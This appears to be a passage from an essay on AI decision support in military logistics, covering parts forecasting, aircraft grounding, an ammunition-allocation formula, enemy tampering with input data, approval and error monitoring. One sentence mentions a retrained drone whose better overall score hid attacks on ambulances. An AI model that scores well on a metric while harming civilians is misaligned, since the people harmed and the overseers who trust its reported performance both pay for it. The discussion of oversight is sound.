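The spare-parts forecast does well, but its feedback can be misleading. If the software predicts 10 pumps a month and the base stocks 10 when mechanics need 15, the records will show only the 10 that were issued, and the forecast will look perfect. Clerks therefore have to record the requests they could not fill, and the software has to learn from those as well.

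In clearing aircraft to fly, as in scheduling maintenance, a model is safer when it adds checks than when it removes them. A squadron could therefore let the model add reasons to ground an aircraft, while an engineer using the usual inspections and limits keeps the authority to clear it. Squadrons would still need protection against false alarms, because an enemy who could feed false fault readings to a whole fleet might ground it. If the same fault appeared on 30 jets in one morning, engineers would have reason to suspect the data.

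Ammunition allocation does badly on all four questions, and a readable alternative exists. Suppose one artillery battery has 600 shells and fires 200 a day, while another has 900 and fires 450 a day. A simple rule would share out 700 new shells so that both could fire for the same number of days:

$$\frac{600+900+700}{200+450} \approx 3.4 \text{ days}$$

The first battery would get 77 shells and the second 623. A commander can see the reason for this split and overrule it if, for example, the first battery will support tomorrow's attack and needs more shells than the rule allows.

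The rule is no better protected against false data than an opaque model. If an enemy changed the second battery's recorded stock from 900 shells to 1,400, that battery would get only 469 new shells, 154 too few. But staff who found the split odd could trace it to that one number and radio the battery to check. With an opaque model, they might not know which of a thousand inputs to check first.

Real allocation involves many more units, several kinds of ammunition and limited transport. Operations research, the mathematical study of such problems, has traditionally produced explainable models, as McKenzie and colleagues note, while many machine-learning systems lack that clarity. In an operations research model, planners can write down each limit, such as the number of lorries, and see which ones determine the result. The inputs can still be opaque. If a neural network supplied the figure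 of 450 shells a day, the formula would carry over any error in it, so staff should compare that figure with the number of shells the battery has been firing.

### Keeping a support model in its place

An armed force that separates data as a safeguard has to choose carefully what to separate. At Minab, an analyst's doubts about the site never reached the main targeting database because they were in another system. Systems should share checked facts freely, such as a stock count with its source and date, but a model's predictions need tighter limits. A readiness forecast in an operational plan should include the model's name and version, the date and a range of likely error. Nobody should copy the forecast into a database as though it were a count of aircraft, or use it to train another model without labelling it as a prediction.

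Each new use also needs its own approval. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* (2025) recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which staff may use decision support. Approval to forecast demand for pumps at home bases would then not cover ammunition at the front, even if the software were the same.

Approval has to be quick or people will avoid it. According to Executive Gov, permission to connect software to Pentagon networks can take up to 18 months, and Stanley said officials were reviewing the process to speed it up. Reviewing each of GenAI.mil's 100,000 agents for one hour would also occupy about 50 people for a year. Most of that time would be wasted if many of the agents do things like filling in travel forms. The four questions could limit human approval to agents whose output enters, for instance, an operational plan or a report to Congress.

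After approval, a service has to keep counting errors, with a separate count for each use. A low overall error rate could hide frequent mistakes about units abroad, just as the retrained drone's better total hid its attacks on ambulances. The service should decide beforehand at what error rate it will stop using the model, and keep enough trained staff to do the work without it.

Finally, a service can avoid much of this work by using an interpretable model wherever it performs as well as an opaque one. It can compare the two by running both on last year's records. Suppose the opaque model gets 890 of 1,000 orders right and a short set of rules gets 880. The ten extra correct orders may justify using the opaque model for office furniture, but for aircraft parts that an enemy would want to delay, the service may prefer the rules, because a supply sergeant can read them and notice when something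 is wrong.
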